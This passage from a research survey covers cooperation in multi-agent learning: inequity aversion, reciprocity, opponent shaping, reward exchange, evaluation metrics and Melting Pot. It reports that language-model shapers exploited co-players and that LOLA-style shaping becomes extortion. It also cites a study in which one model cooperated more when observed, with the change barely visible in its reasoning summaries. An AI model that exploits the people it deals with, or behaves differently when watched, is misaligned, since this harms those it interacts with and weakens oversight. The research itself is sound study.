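where α is the weight on an agent's own reward. When ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more. They apply the formula to returns, because players in Cleanup rarely collect rewards at the same moment. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents collected more in total and divided it more equally than ordinary learners or agents with only an aversion to inequality.

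The preference for equality also gives some protection. With α = 1/2 and ρ = −1, the formula gives 3 when both players spare, 1 when both fell, and 0 when one exploits the other. These values turn the grove into a Stag Hunt, where an agent with this preference matches the other player's choice.

### Disliking inequality

Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues brought to Cleanup and Harvest in 2018, leads to the same place by subtracting penalties. In its simplest two-player form, player 1 trains on

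r̂₁ = r₁ − α max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

Here α penalises having less than the co-player, and β penalises having more. In the grove, a player who fells while the other spares trains on a reward of 4 − 4β, which is less than the 3 from mutual sparing once β exceeds 1/4. The exploited player trains on −4α, so felling is still the better choice against a player who fells. A large enough β therefore removes greed, the incentive to exploit a sparer, but not fear, the incentive to fell to avoid being exploited, so two inequity-averse agents can still end up felling everything.

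The coefficients of inequity aversion have to suit the payoffs. Altmann and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0.05 on a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, T = 0, S = −3 and P = −2. This failed to produce cooperation, which isn't surprising, because β would have to exceed 1/3 to remove greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator.

In longer games, agents compare smoothed rewards, eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t), where λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. A related method, social value orientation, computes the angle whose tangent is the others' average smoothed reward divided by the agent's own. The method penalises the agent for any deviation from a target angle, and at a target of 45° the two rewards are equal.

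Both methods caused problems when Demir and colleagues gave half the agents in Harvest less reward per apple. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such a large penalty for being behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, both groups fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward agents to close the reward gap.

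Their version changes three things:

- Each agent's smoothed reward becomes (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min), its position within the range that agent has experienced so far.
- A multiplier φᵢ lets the researcher give a stronger social preference to agents with more influence over the game.
- Agents learn how others are doing from those they can see, who also pass on what they know about players out of sight.

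In Harvest with unequal rewards, this raised returns and closed the gap between the groups in time spent out of the game. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward, both players learned to collect only coins of their own colour when trained with the adjusted form of inequity aversion.

The rescaling has a weakness that the experiments don't test. Suppose a partner has exploited a player from the start, so the player's smoothed reward has never risen above 0.2. At 0.2, the player is at the top of its own range and scores 1. A partner whose smoothed reward is at its maximum of 20 also scores 1, so the method would treat the two as equals.

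A planner can also produce a fair division. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 redesign the prompts, feedback and helper code that a second language model used to write a program for playing Cleanup. All of the designs included an explicit fairness rule, usually a rota for cleaning, when the goal was to maximize the return of the worst-off player, but none did when the goal was to maximize total reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, aiming for the worst-off player raised a measure of equality from 0.55 to 0.98 and lowered the total reward by about 1%. But one program controlled all ten players, so no player could skip a turn. Gallego therefore describes the task as coordination, in which players have no individual incentives to resist.

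### Answering defection with defection

Tit-for-tat, a classic strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich extended the idea to games where cooperating requires a whole policy rather than a single move. Their agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy in advance. It starts with the cooperative policy and switches temporarily to the defecting one when the co-player gains by deviating from cooperation.

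Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the method of Morri and colleagues, drops the advance training and needs no access to the co-player's rewards. It works as follows:

1. The agent learns Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ), its own expected return when it takes action aᵢ and the co-player takes aⱼ.
2. A second model predicts âⱼ, the co-player's response to each action the agent might take.
3. The agent estimates the co-player's return by putting itself in the co-player's place, which means swapping the two actions in its own Q.
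4. It trains a cooperative policy on Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + αQ(s, âⱼ, aᵢ), and a defecting policy on the same expression with a minus sign.

Suppose α = 1 and the agent expects its partner to spare on a single morning in the grove. Sparing scores 3 + 3 = 6 and felling scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the cooperative policy spares. With the minus sign, sparing scores 3 − 3 = 0 and felling scores 4 − 0 = 4.

To decide when to switch, the agent keeps a running total of its disappointments:

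Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + δₜ)

Here δₜ is the agent's expected value if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value of what the co-player actually did. Once G passes a threshold, the agent defects for K steps, then resets G to zero and tries cooperating again. If the cooperative policy spares 90% of the time, the expected value for an agent that spares is 2.7 logs. A partner who fells adds 2.7 to G, and one who spares subtracts 0.3. With a threshold of 5, two fellings in a row trigger defection, but nine mornings of sparing cancel out a single felling.

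Against an ordinary PPO learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with only the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 while the learner averaged 3.7. When the agent could switch between its two policies, the pair's total rose from 4.4 to 5.99 out of 6, even when the agent was still learning both policies during play. The total rose because the PPO learner had learned that the gains from defecting didn't last.

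The benefit of the switching agent is doubtful in two-player Cleanup. Two PPO learners scored 14 in total, PPO with a switching agent scored 16, and PPO with an agent that always cooperated scored 18, but the runs varied enough that these results overlap. The switching agent also tried to fire at its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 for cooperative agents in self-play. A player removed by the beam can't clean the water, so the punisher also gets fewer apples.

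The method is limited to two players, partly because an agent has to know whom to punish. Swapping places also assumes that the co-player has the same actions and ranks the outcomes in the same order. The size of the payoffs can differ, and the method still worked when Morri and colleagues made them unequal.

### Shaping what the co-player learns

Reciprocity works on a learner because it changes which behaviour pays. Opponent shaping builds that effect into the agent's own update. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and others published in 2018, player 1 looks one step ahead in player 2's learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies and η is player 2's learning rate, player 1 maximises

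V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂)

where ∇V₂ is the gradient of player 2's return with respect to its own parameters θ₂.

On a single morning in the grove this changes nothing, because player 2 gains by felling whatever player 1 does. Over many mornings, player 1 can make its choice depend on player 2's. Suppose player 1 fells unless player 2 spared the previous morning, in which case it spares with probability k. If player 2 spares with probability b, the average returns per morning are

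V₁ = 1 + 3b − kb
V₂ = 1 + 3kb − b

Player 2's gradient is 3k − 1, so it learns to spare more often once k exceeds 1/3.

An independent learner in player 1's place would never raise k, because if b stays at 0.5, raising k from 0 to 0.1 lowers V₁ from 2.5 to 2.45. LOLA takes player 2's next update into account. With η = 0.1, that update lowers b to 0.40 if k is 0 but only to 0.43 if k is 0.1, which makes V₁ 2.20 and 2.25 respectively. The higher k now gives a higher V₁, so player 1 starts to reciprocate.

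The same formulas show how shaping turns into the kind of exploitation that game theorists call extortion. At k = 0.4, player 2 still learns to spare every time. Player 1 then gets 3.6 logs and player 2 gets 1.2, barely more than the 1 it would get from mutual felling.

#### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* argues that extortion can lead to cooperation. Its agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. They were not told which they were facing, so they had to infer it from the moves and adapt within the episode.

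The researchers studied this process one step at a time. They first trained an agent on the random strategies alone, and it learned to find the best response to each. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When two such extorters trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Agents that knew their co-player's identity from the start, or that never met the random strategies, ended in mutual defection. The experiments used a single matrix game, so it isn't clear whether the mechanism would work in an environment where cooperation takes skill.

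#### Shaping with less information

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, rewards and learning rule. It also assumes that the co-player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA.

Advantage Alignment, a 2025 successor, avoids computing the co-player's update. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives the modified advantage, which for two players is

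A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ × (discounted sum of Aᵢ over past steps) × Aⱼ(t)

If the past has gone well for agent i, the formula favours actions that help agent j. Suppose βγ = 0.5 and an action has an advantage of −1 for agent i and 3 for agent j. If the past was worth +2 to agent i, the action's modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2. If the past was worth −2, the modified advantage is −1 − 0.5 × 2 × 3 = −4. So this form of shaping is also a kind of reciprocity. The formula can be used in PPO and with more than two players, but it requires an estimate of the other players' advantages.

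Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a network to learn the update rule itself. After each match, their method, DUOS, uses the agent's own record of the moves and its own rewards to set how much the probability of each action changes. The researchers trained this rule over many "lifetimes" of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. The agent faced copies of itself in 40% of lifetimes, ordinary learners in another 40%, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected in the remaining 20%. The researchers then added opponents trained specifically to exploit the rule.

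In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation came from how DUOS changed its policy over time. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

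DUOS had the best average in a tournament of five games, but its rank varied from game to game. In Chicken, DUOS and two other shaping methods did not swerve, which led to frequent crashes. In a grid game with coins, the rule DUOS discovered was almost the same as ordinary learning, and it came third of five. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because their version of it failed their reproduction checks.

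#### Language models as shapers

Language models can also learn to shape co-players. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the shapers exploited their co-players in all three games tested, regardless of how the co-players initially behaved. The shapers reduced their own cooperation faster, and to a lower level, against co-players that started out more cooperative.

One defence is to penalise an agent for being exploitable. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train language models to maximise

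J = u − λₑe − λ_c c − λₓx

where u is the model's own payoff, e is how much adversaries gain against it, c measures harmful collusion, x measures harm to others, and the λs are weights. They measure e from mutual cooperation. With the grove's payoffs, a permanent feller would get 4 − 3 = 1 against a model that always spares, and 1 − 3 = −2 against one that always fells. The e term alone would thus favour felling, and the objective relies on u and x to counter this.

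The penalty removed the adversaries' advantage in Kuhn Poker, a poker game with three cards. It also corrected the models' tendency to cooperate too much, a side effect of their earlier training on expert play. In an early run on the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, exploitability fell only from about 0.33 to 0.31. Arumugam and colleagues measured exploitability only against adversaries they chose, so a new kind of exploiter could still succeed.

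### Paying each other

Agents can also change one another's incentives directly by exchanging reward during training. In a method called MATE, agents give fixed tokens worth x to partners who cooperate. This changes the payoffs to R + 2x for mutual cooperation, T − x for exploiting and S + x for being exploited. In the grove, x has to be at least 1. If the value of a log doubles, x has to be at least 2, so a token worth 1 is no longer enough, even though the dilemma is the same.

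Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE to avoid this by exchanging differences in reward. At each step:

1. An agent whose step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward for the current stretch of training minus the number it received.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave.

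Suppose player 2 keeps felling while player 1 spares. Player 2 sends 4, and player 1, whose average is 0, replies −4. Player 2 then trains on a reward of 0 and player 1 on a reward of 4. The exchange swaps T and S, so sparing is the better choice whatever the partner does. If every log doubles in value, the differences double too, and the result is the same.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two coin games and a twelve-player Harvest while reward sizes rose steadily, decayed, jumped or oscillated. Agents trained with DRIVE cooperated as much as before, except when oscillating rewards came close to zero and cooperation dipped. MATE handled the changes only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards. The proof that DRIVE is unaffected covers changes that scale or shift everyone's rewards equally.

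The method is vulnerable to dishonesty, because a false reply can penalise an innocent neighbour. The formula can also penalise skill as if it were exploitation. When both players fell trees, player 1 gets 0.5 logs and player 2, who has a better axe, gets 3.5. If both rewards match expectations, both players send requests, and the exchange moves 3 logs' worth of reward from player 2 to player 1 twice. Although both players have done the same thing, player 1 then trains on a reward of 6.5 and player 2 on −2.5, which would give player 1 no reason to stop felling.

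### Recognising partners and rivals during play

All the methods so far concern how agents treat a familiar kind of co-player. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation, in which one agent must cope with unfamiliar teammates, unfamiliar opponents and a new environment at once. HogRider did something similar on a small scale when it inferred which of two programs it was playing with.

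Their method doesn't sort co-players into named types. It adjusts the policy network itself:

1. During training, it stores many co-player policies and draws a random set for each episode.
2. It keeps a memory of what co-players observed and did, and translates their observations into the learner's point of view.
3. When the learner faces a new situation, the method finds the closest matches in memory and takes each co-player's most common action there.
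4. A second network, the hypernetwork, turns these actions and each co-player's position in the group into weights for the first two layers of the learner's policy. Ordinary training supplies the remaining weights.

Wang and colleagues trained the learner on StarCraft battles with three or eight units a side, then tested it in a battle of five against six. It won 76% of games, compared with 58% for the best of the three earlier methods. It also scored highest in a cooperative cooking game and in six games from the Melting Pot test suite. In the suite's Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 12.3, compared with 9.8 for the best earlier method and 6.65 for a version without the hypernetwork. In Stag Hunt, it led by 14.6 to 13.7, a difference within the spread of the results.

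These scores don't measure how the learner treated its co-players. The co-players followed fixed policies throughout each test, so a high score in the Prisoner's Dilemma could come from exploiting those that always cooperate. For the same reason, the learner never had to detect a partner becoming a rival. A method that looks up past behaviour may be slow to detect this change, because most of the records in its memory would still show the partner cooperating.

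### When a partner turns rival

| Method | What it needs from co-players | Where researchers tested it | If a partner starts to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Observations and actions during training | Small two-dimensional worlds | Adapts only through more training |
| Reward sharing | Rewards | Cleanup, Harvest | Keeps cooperating if w is above 1/2 |
| Inequity aversion | Recent rewards | Coins, Cleanup, Harvest | Has reason to defect too, but may also attack a partner that is merely better off |
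| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | Actions, and a similar ranking of outcomes | Matrix games, two-player Cleanup | Defects for K steps, then tries again |
| LOLA | Parameters, rewards and learning rule | Matrix games, a coin game | Tries to steer the partner's learning |
| DUOS | Actions | Matrix games, a coin game | Revises its policy after each match |
| DRIVE | Honest reports of reward | Prisoner's Dilemma, coin games, Harvest | Moves reward from the defector to the victim during training |
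| Wang and colleagues' method | Records of past behaviour | StarCraft, a cooking game, Melting Pot | Untested |

The methods that respond most clearly to defection were tested in the smallest environments. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, for example, assumes that each player sees the full state. None of these experiments took place in Minecraft, where an agent might not see a partner cut down a tree and could mistake a slow partner for a selfish one.

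Retaliation also depends on the partner still having something to lose, and shaping depends on the partner still learning. A player who helps for ten nights and then takes everything on the last day isn't learning at that point, so LOLA has no update to influence, and K steps of punishment come too late.

A real alignment shift is harder still. When player 2 finds the better axe, it prefers mutual felling to mutual sparing. A reciprocating player 1 would judge player 2's interests by its own payoffs, count the felling as defection and punish it by felling too, which would give player 2 the outcome it now prefers. The contract described earlier, in which player 1 compensates player 2 in logs, would keep both players sparing, but none of these methods trains an agent to offer one.

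The experiments on changing conditions don't cover this case. Altmann and colleagues changed the size of rewards but kept the dilemma intact, and Demir and colleagues made players unequal from the start. Morri and colleagues' test against PPO could cover it if, halfway through training, one player's payoff for mutual defection rose above its payoff for mutual cooperation. The test would then show whether the switching agent keeps punishing a partner that mutual defection no longer hurts.

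## Measuring cooperation and competition in a game without a single score

When player 2 finds the better axe and starts cutting down trees, its return rises, player 1's falls, and the grove disappears. Whether the pair is doing better or worse depends on which of these a researcher measures.

A win rate describes both sides of a zero-sum game, and the team's reward describes everyone in a cooperative game, but neither works in the grove. A player who fells while the other spares wins 4–0. Mutual sparing and mutual felling both count as draws, although each player gets 3 logs when both spare and only 1 when both fell. The team's total separates those two outcomes, but it is the same for a 4–0 split as for a 2–2 split.

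Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed incentives, and they introduced four measures for their commons with twelve learners.

### Five ways to score a group

Suppose N players play for T steps, and Rᵢ is player i's total reward without discounting. For one episode the measures are:

- **Efficiency**, the group's reward per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T
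- **Equality**: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.
- **Sustainability**: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which player i collects a reward. It is higher when the resource lasts longer.
- **Peace**: P = (NT − steps that players spend tagged out) / T, which is the average number of players in the game at any moment.

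Gallego also uses the return of the worst-off player, min Rᵢ.

In this invented example, four players share a fenced grove for 100 steps. In one outcome, a player uses a beam to keep the others away from the best trees. The trees last until the end, and the other three players spend a combined 90 steps out of the game. In the other outcome, nobody fires a beam, and the players have felled all the trees by step 50.

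| | Guarded grove | Peaceful grove |
|---|---|---|
| Logs per player | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Efficiency | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Equality | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Sustainability | about 50 | about 25 |
| Peace | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Worst-off return | 10 | 20 |

In the guarded grove, the six pairs of players differ by 40, 50, 50, 10, 10 and 0 logs, or 160 in total. The formula counts each pair twice, so equality is E = 1 − 320/800 = 0.6.

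The guarded grove is better on efficiency and sustainability, and the peaceful one is better on the other three measures. More data would not settle which grove is better overall, because the measures reflect different views of what a good outcome is. Reporting all five at least lets readers apply their own view.

Each measure can also mislead. Equality ignores the total reward. In one of Gallego's comparison runs, a language model wrote a program for Cleanup in which everybody cleaned and nobody ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but efficiency was −2.87. Negative rewards can also push equality above its normal maximum of 1. For example, two players with −10 and −30 score 1.25. The minimum depends on the number of players. If one of N players takes everything, equality is 1/N, which is 0.5 for two players and 0.08 for twelve. The 4–0 split in the grove therefore scores 0.5, even though one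 player got everything.

Clumsy play can raise the sustainability score, because an agent that takes a long time to find its first apple raises the average collection time. The worst-off player's return reveals many failures that equality misses, but it depends on a single player, so one unlucky death can change it a lot. It is most informative alongside the average return. In Gallego's best Cleanup programs for maximizing this return, the worst-off of ten players got 290 and the average player about 316.

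Most of these measures also assume that a point is worth the same to every player, which is doubtful if half the players receive 0.5 points per apple and the rest receive 1.5. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) avoids comparing points between players by scoring an agent on the proportion of players that follow jointly cooperative strategies. However, this requires deciding beforehand which strategies are cooperative, which is also difficult.

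### Does the best algorithm depend on the reward?

Researchers often use returns to rank training methods, and in a mixed-motive game the ranking can depend on how much each agent's reward includes the others' payoffs. Pant and Yu tested this in Coopetition-Gym by training 16 learning algorithms on 20 environments under three settings. If πᵢ is player i's own payoff, the rewards are:

- private: πᵢ
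- integrated: πᵢ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼπⱼ, summed over the other players, plus terms for matters such as trust in some environments
- cooperative: the average payoff of all players

The weight Dᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from Dⱼᵢ. In an environment based on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64.

Pant and Yu compared the best independent learner with the best method that uses centralised training. In 11 of the 20 environments, switching from private to integrated rewards changed which of the two did better. In nine of those, independent learning did better with private rewards and centralised training did better with integrated ones. In an environment based on Apple's App Store, for example, independent learning was 8.1% ahead with private rewards, 1.7% behind with integrated rewards and 3.5% behind with cooperative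 ones.

Some of these reversals may be noise. Across the five environments about reciprocity, which include the App Store, centralised training led by 2.9% under integrated rewards, but the 95% confidence interval included zero. The reward setting made a clearer difference in an environment based on the Apache web-server project. MADDPG and two related algorithms broke down numerically in all 39 runs with integrated rewards and all 39 with cooperative rewards, but in only 4 of 39 with private rewards. A benchmark with only one of these settings would have suggested that the algorithms either always fail or usually work.

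The returns include whatever the setting adds to the reward, so a change in ranking reflects both what the agents learned and how the researchers scored them. Rescoring all the trained policies on private payoffs and on the worst-off player's payoff would separate the two effects.

### Counting what players do

Returns don't show how players treated each other, so researchers also count particular kinds of behaviour. Each count has innocent and hostile explanations.

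A low attack rate may mean only that agents haven't learned what attacking is good for. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, peace rose steadily before the harvest collapsed, because the agents had found no benefit in tagging, and it fell while the harvest recovered. A high attack rate is ambiguous too. In Craftax-Coop, by Al Omari and colleagues, teammates can hurt each other by accident, so a hit during a crowded fight with monsters is weak evidence of hostility. Counting only hits with no monster nearby would be better.

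Proximity can't distinguish agents that are cooperating from an agent hunting another, or from agents that happen to be mining in the same place. Ye and colleagues measured it in MAC as the fraction of steps in which agents could see each other, with each agent seeing an area of seven by nine squares. Deaths can lower this fraction, because an episode continues until every agent has died and dead agents are invisible to the rest. If two agents walk side by side until one dies halfway through the episode, their proximity may be 0.5. The lower proximity that Ye and colleagues found when they rewarded attacks could therefore be partly due to earlier deaths, and not only to agents avoiding each other. Cooperating agents can also be far apart, since agents in Craftax-Coop can trade at any distance.

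The number of trades doesn't measure their terms or usefulness, and the agents that traded most in Craftax-Coop finished with the lowest return. In Minecraft, one player dropping bread and another picking it up might be a gift, half of a swap or a theft. Recording what the first player receives in return over the next few minutes would help distinguish these cases. Craftax-Coop lets an agent revive a dead teammate by walking up to it, which is harder to do by accident than standing close to a teammate.

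An agent that uses another player's crafting table benefits from it, but the other player may not have meant to help. A count of borrowed tools would also include tools stolen from another player's chest. A better test is whether an agent builds more tables, or puts them in places more convenient for others, when other players are present.

### How much of the effort counted?

Instead of counting one kind of action, a researcher can ask which actions led to the result. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, do this for teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents in an online role-playing game. Each team has a shared goal, and the agents have different skills. The measure, causal collaboration effectiveness, works as follows:

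1. A language model picks out the actions that directly completed the task.
2. It goes back through the game one round at a time, adding every action that helped make possible an action already on the list.
3. The score is the number of actions on the list divided by the number of actions the whole team took. A failed task scores 0.

In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The lumberjack's gifts of logs count as contributing actions because the others made parts from them. In Shu and colleagues' worked example, 12 of the team's 27 actions contributed, giving a score of 0.44.

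Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 0.320, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.294. Shu and colleagues take this to mean that less than a third of all actions contributed to success. But much of the shortfall comes from failed tasks, which score zero. Gemini completed 52% of the tasks and Claude 45%. On completed tasks alone, Claude scored higher, with 0.653 to Gemini's 0.609. These are small models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

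The judgements seem fairly reliable, since a person agreed with the language model on 69 of 84 actions. However, both had instructions to include anything even slightly helpful, so the scores are upper limits.

The measure also has an individual version, the fraction of an agent's own actions that contributed to the goal. This would be useful in mixed-motive games, but it needs a single goal to trace back from. A researcher could trace each player's goal separately and measure what fraction of player 2's actions helped player 1. The results might be odd, though, because if player 1 steals iron from player 2 and makes a pickaxe, player 2's digging counts as a contribution. Sabotage also counts the same as standing idle, since neither is recorded as a contributing action.

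*Beyond Task Performance* (2026) uses an agent's marginal contribution, which is the team's performance minus its performance without that agent. This captures harm, since the value is negative if the team does better without the agent. In a crowded commons, though, removing even a considerate harvester could raise the total, because the apples would have more time to regrow. Replacing the agent with a program that takes the same number of apples but ignores the other players would separate the effect of its consumption from the effect of how it treats them. The result also depends on which measure of performance the researcher chooses. *Agents that Matter* (2026) points out that the same kind of calculation credits agents with success if the researcher measures accuracy, and with using up resources if the researcher measures cost.

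### Unable or unwilling?

A player that leaves its partner to guard the door alone may be selfish, or it may be lost. *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents keep track of what others know, found both kinds of problem in communication. In cooperative tasks, agents usually failed because a useful fact never reached the partner who needed it. In mixed-motive tasks, they also had to decide whether to share the fact at all. An observer who sees only that a message wasn't sent can't tell whether the agent withheld it or forgot to send it.

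*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that cooperation is "only interesting when defection pays", and that a shared reward therefore tests only coordination. This is a good reason to train agents with both individual and shared rewards. Suppose two agents with individual rewards guard the door together on 30% of nights. If the same kind of agents trained on a shared reward do so on 35%, ability is probably the main limit. If they do so on 90%, the first pair could have learned to guard together but had too little incentive. The comparison is imperfect because a shared reward also makes credit assignment harder.

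Several other controls help:

- **Remove the other players.** The single agent that Perolat and colleagues trained on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so overharvesting by twelve was probably not just incompetence. In AgentWorld, one agent with every role and item completed 28.6% of the tasks, more than the 22.9% for a team that could not communicate. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of teamwork.
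- **Match skills.** Researchers can train every agent until it can both attack and hand over food when rewarded for doing so, and only then put the agents together.
- **Vary scarcity.** An agent that hoards food because it is short should share more when there is plenty. One that never learned how to share should not change much.
- **Check the temptation.** Pant and Yu tested scripted players that cooperated at first and then defected for the rest of the episode, with the switch anywhere from halfway to nearly the end. In none of 504 tests did the defector gain at its partners' expense. An agent that stays loyal to the end in these environments hasn't resisted much.

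Willingness to cooperate can also have different causes. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) gave language models a choice of jobs that earned credits for themselves and for another model. Each model had to pay for its own upkeep and would be shut down if it ran out of credits. In one condition the other model would never learn of the choice, and in another future partners would see a record of it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits when its choices were public, which suggests that reputation influenced its choices. Claude Fable 5.1 gave most partners' credits about as much weight as its own, whether or not anyone would know. A test with only public choices would have shown both models to be cooperative without revealing this difference.

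Asking models for their reasons is useful alongside measuring their behaviour, but is a poor substitute for it. *M3-BENCH* (2026) uses a judge to assess the reasons an agent gives for individual decisions in mixed-motive games. But Perrault and Wilder found that several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. They also warn that current models' behaviour changes easily with the framing, so results from one artificial setting may not carry over to another.

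### Measuring by phase

An average over an episode can hide the behaviour that makes mixed-motive games interesting. Suppose three pairs of identical agents face two decisions from the three-phase example, the night and the diamond, each once a day.

| Pair | Guards the door | Accepts the coin toss | Average cooperation | Reward per player per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 6 |
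| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3 |

Three pairs of players can have the same average level of cooperation but behave differently. Pair A cooperates when both players gain from it and competes when only one can win. Pair B cooperates equally in both situations, and pair C does the opposite of pair A. Their rewards differ, but the rewards alone don't show why, because a pair that guarded a door badly could earn as little as one that refused to guard it.

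To measure cooperation and competition by phase, a researcher has to define the phases from the state of the game, such as nightfall or the discovery of an axe. Defining them from the agents' behaviour would be circular, because every attack would then fall in a "competitive" phase. If no event marks the change, the researcher can save the game at several moments and continue from each save twice, once with player 1 helping player 2 and once with player 1 opposing them. Comparing both players' returns shows whether their interests are aligned at that moment, at least for the policies used. Each comparison needs many repeats, which take a lot of compute in a game as slow as Minecraft.

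Deaths can distort these figures too. Agents that die on the first night are missing from the afternoon, so a fall in cooperation from night to afternoon might only mean that the cooperative agents died first. Starting some runs in the afternoon, with everyone alive, would avoid this.

For a sudden change, such as finding the axe, it helps to line up all the runs at that moment and compare behaviour just before and just after. This also shows how long each agent takes to respond. The researcher should also repeat the runs without the axe, because if player 2 still starts felling at the same hour, the axe was not the reason.

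## Testing agents with unfamiliar and changing partners

In the night phase of the three-phase example, an agent that always guards the door averages 4q crates of food and one that always hides averages 1 + 2q, where q is the share of partners who guard. The guard therefore ranks higher only when q is above 1/2. Testing each agent with copies of itself would favour the guard, but a guard among strangers who all hide would get nothing.

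An agent that matches its partner, guarding with guards and hiding with hiders, averages 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. This is at least as good as always guarding or always hiding for every q, provided the agent can tell what kind of partner it has. A useful test therefore needs several kinds of partner, including some that change.

### Melting Pot

The most developed test of this kind is Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) motivates it with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with both.

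Each test, called a scenario, combines a game with two groups of players. The focal population consists of the agents being evaluated, and the background population consists of bots that the testers trained separately. A test works as follows:

1. Researchers train the focal agents in the game by any method they like, but without the bots.
2. Training ends, and the agents' networks stay fixed from then on.
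3. The testers fill some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with bots.
4. They average the returns of the focal agents, leaving out the bots.

To compare scenarios, they rescale this average R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R_min and R_max are the averages for the worst and best agents on that scenario. The worst agent usually acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario.

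Focal agents are residents when they outnumber the bots and visitors when they are outnumbered. Resident scenarios mostly test whether a group keeps cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots are present. Visitor scenarios test whether an agent can work out the bots' conventions and follow them.

Another kind of scenario has no bots and fills every place with copies of one focal agent. This reveals when a group depends on a fixed division of labour. In a game where players keep two chemical cycles running, agents trained with the OPRE method scored an average of 237.9 in their own training group, but 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent. Each agent had apparently learned one job and relied on others to do the rest.

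### Ten partners for a stag hunter

In Melting Pot's Stag Hunt, players walk around collecting tokens that stand for stag or hare. When one player hits another with a beam, both get rewards that depend on what they have collected. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 2. Rewards for mixed collections are weighted by the proportion of each token, so a player with three stag tokens and one hare token gets 3.5 against a pure stag hunter and 0.5 against a pure hare hunter.

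In a stag hunt, hunting stag pays better than hunting hare if more than half of a player's possible partners also hunt stag. In one eight-player scenario, five focal agents play with three bots that always hunt hare. If all the focal agents hunt stag, each has four stag hunters among its seven possible partners and earns about 2.3 on average, slightly more than the 2 for hare. If another hare hunter replaced one of the focal agents, the average would drop to about 1.7.

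Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. The two-player version of Stag Hunt has ten:

| The partner | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| Always hunts stag or always hunts hare, and the agent doesn't know which | Finds out, then does the same |
| Always hunts stag | Hunts stag |
| Always hunts hare | Hunts hare |
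| Hunts stag until the agent hunts hare once, then hunts hare forever | Hunts stag every time |
| Does the same, but only after two hares | Hunts stag |
| Copies the agent's last choice | Hunts stag |
| Copies, but occasionally hunts hare anyway | Hunts stag and forgives the lapses |
| Hunts stag for a while, then switches to hare | Hunts stag, then switches too |
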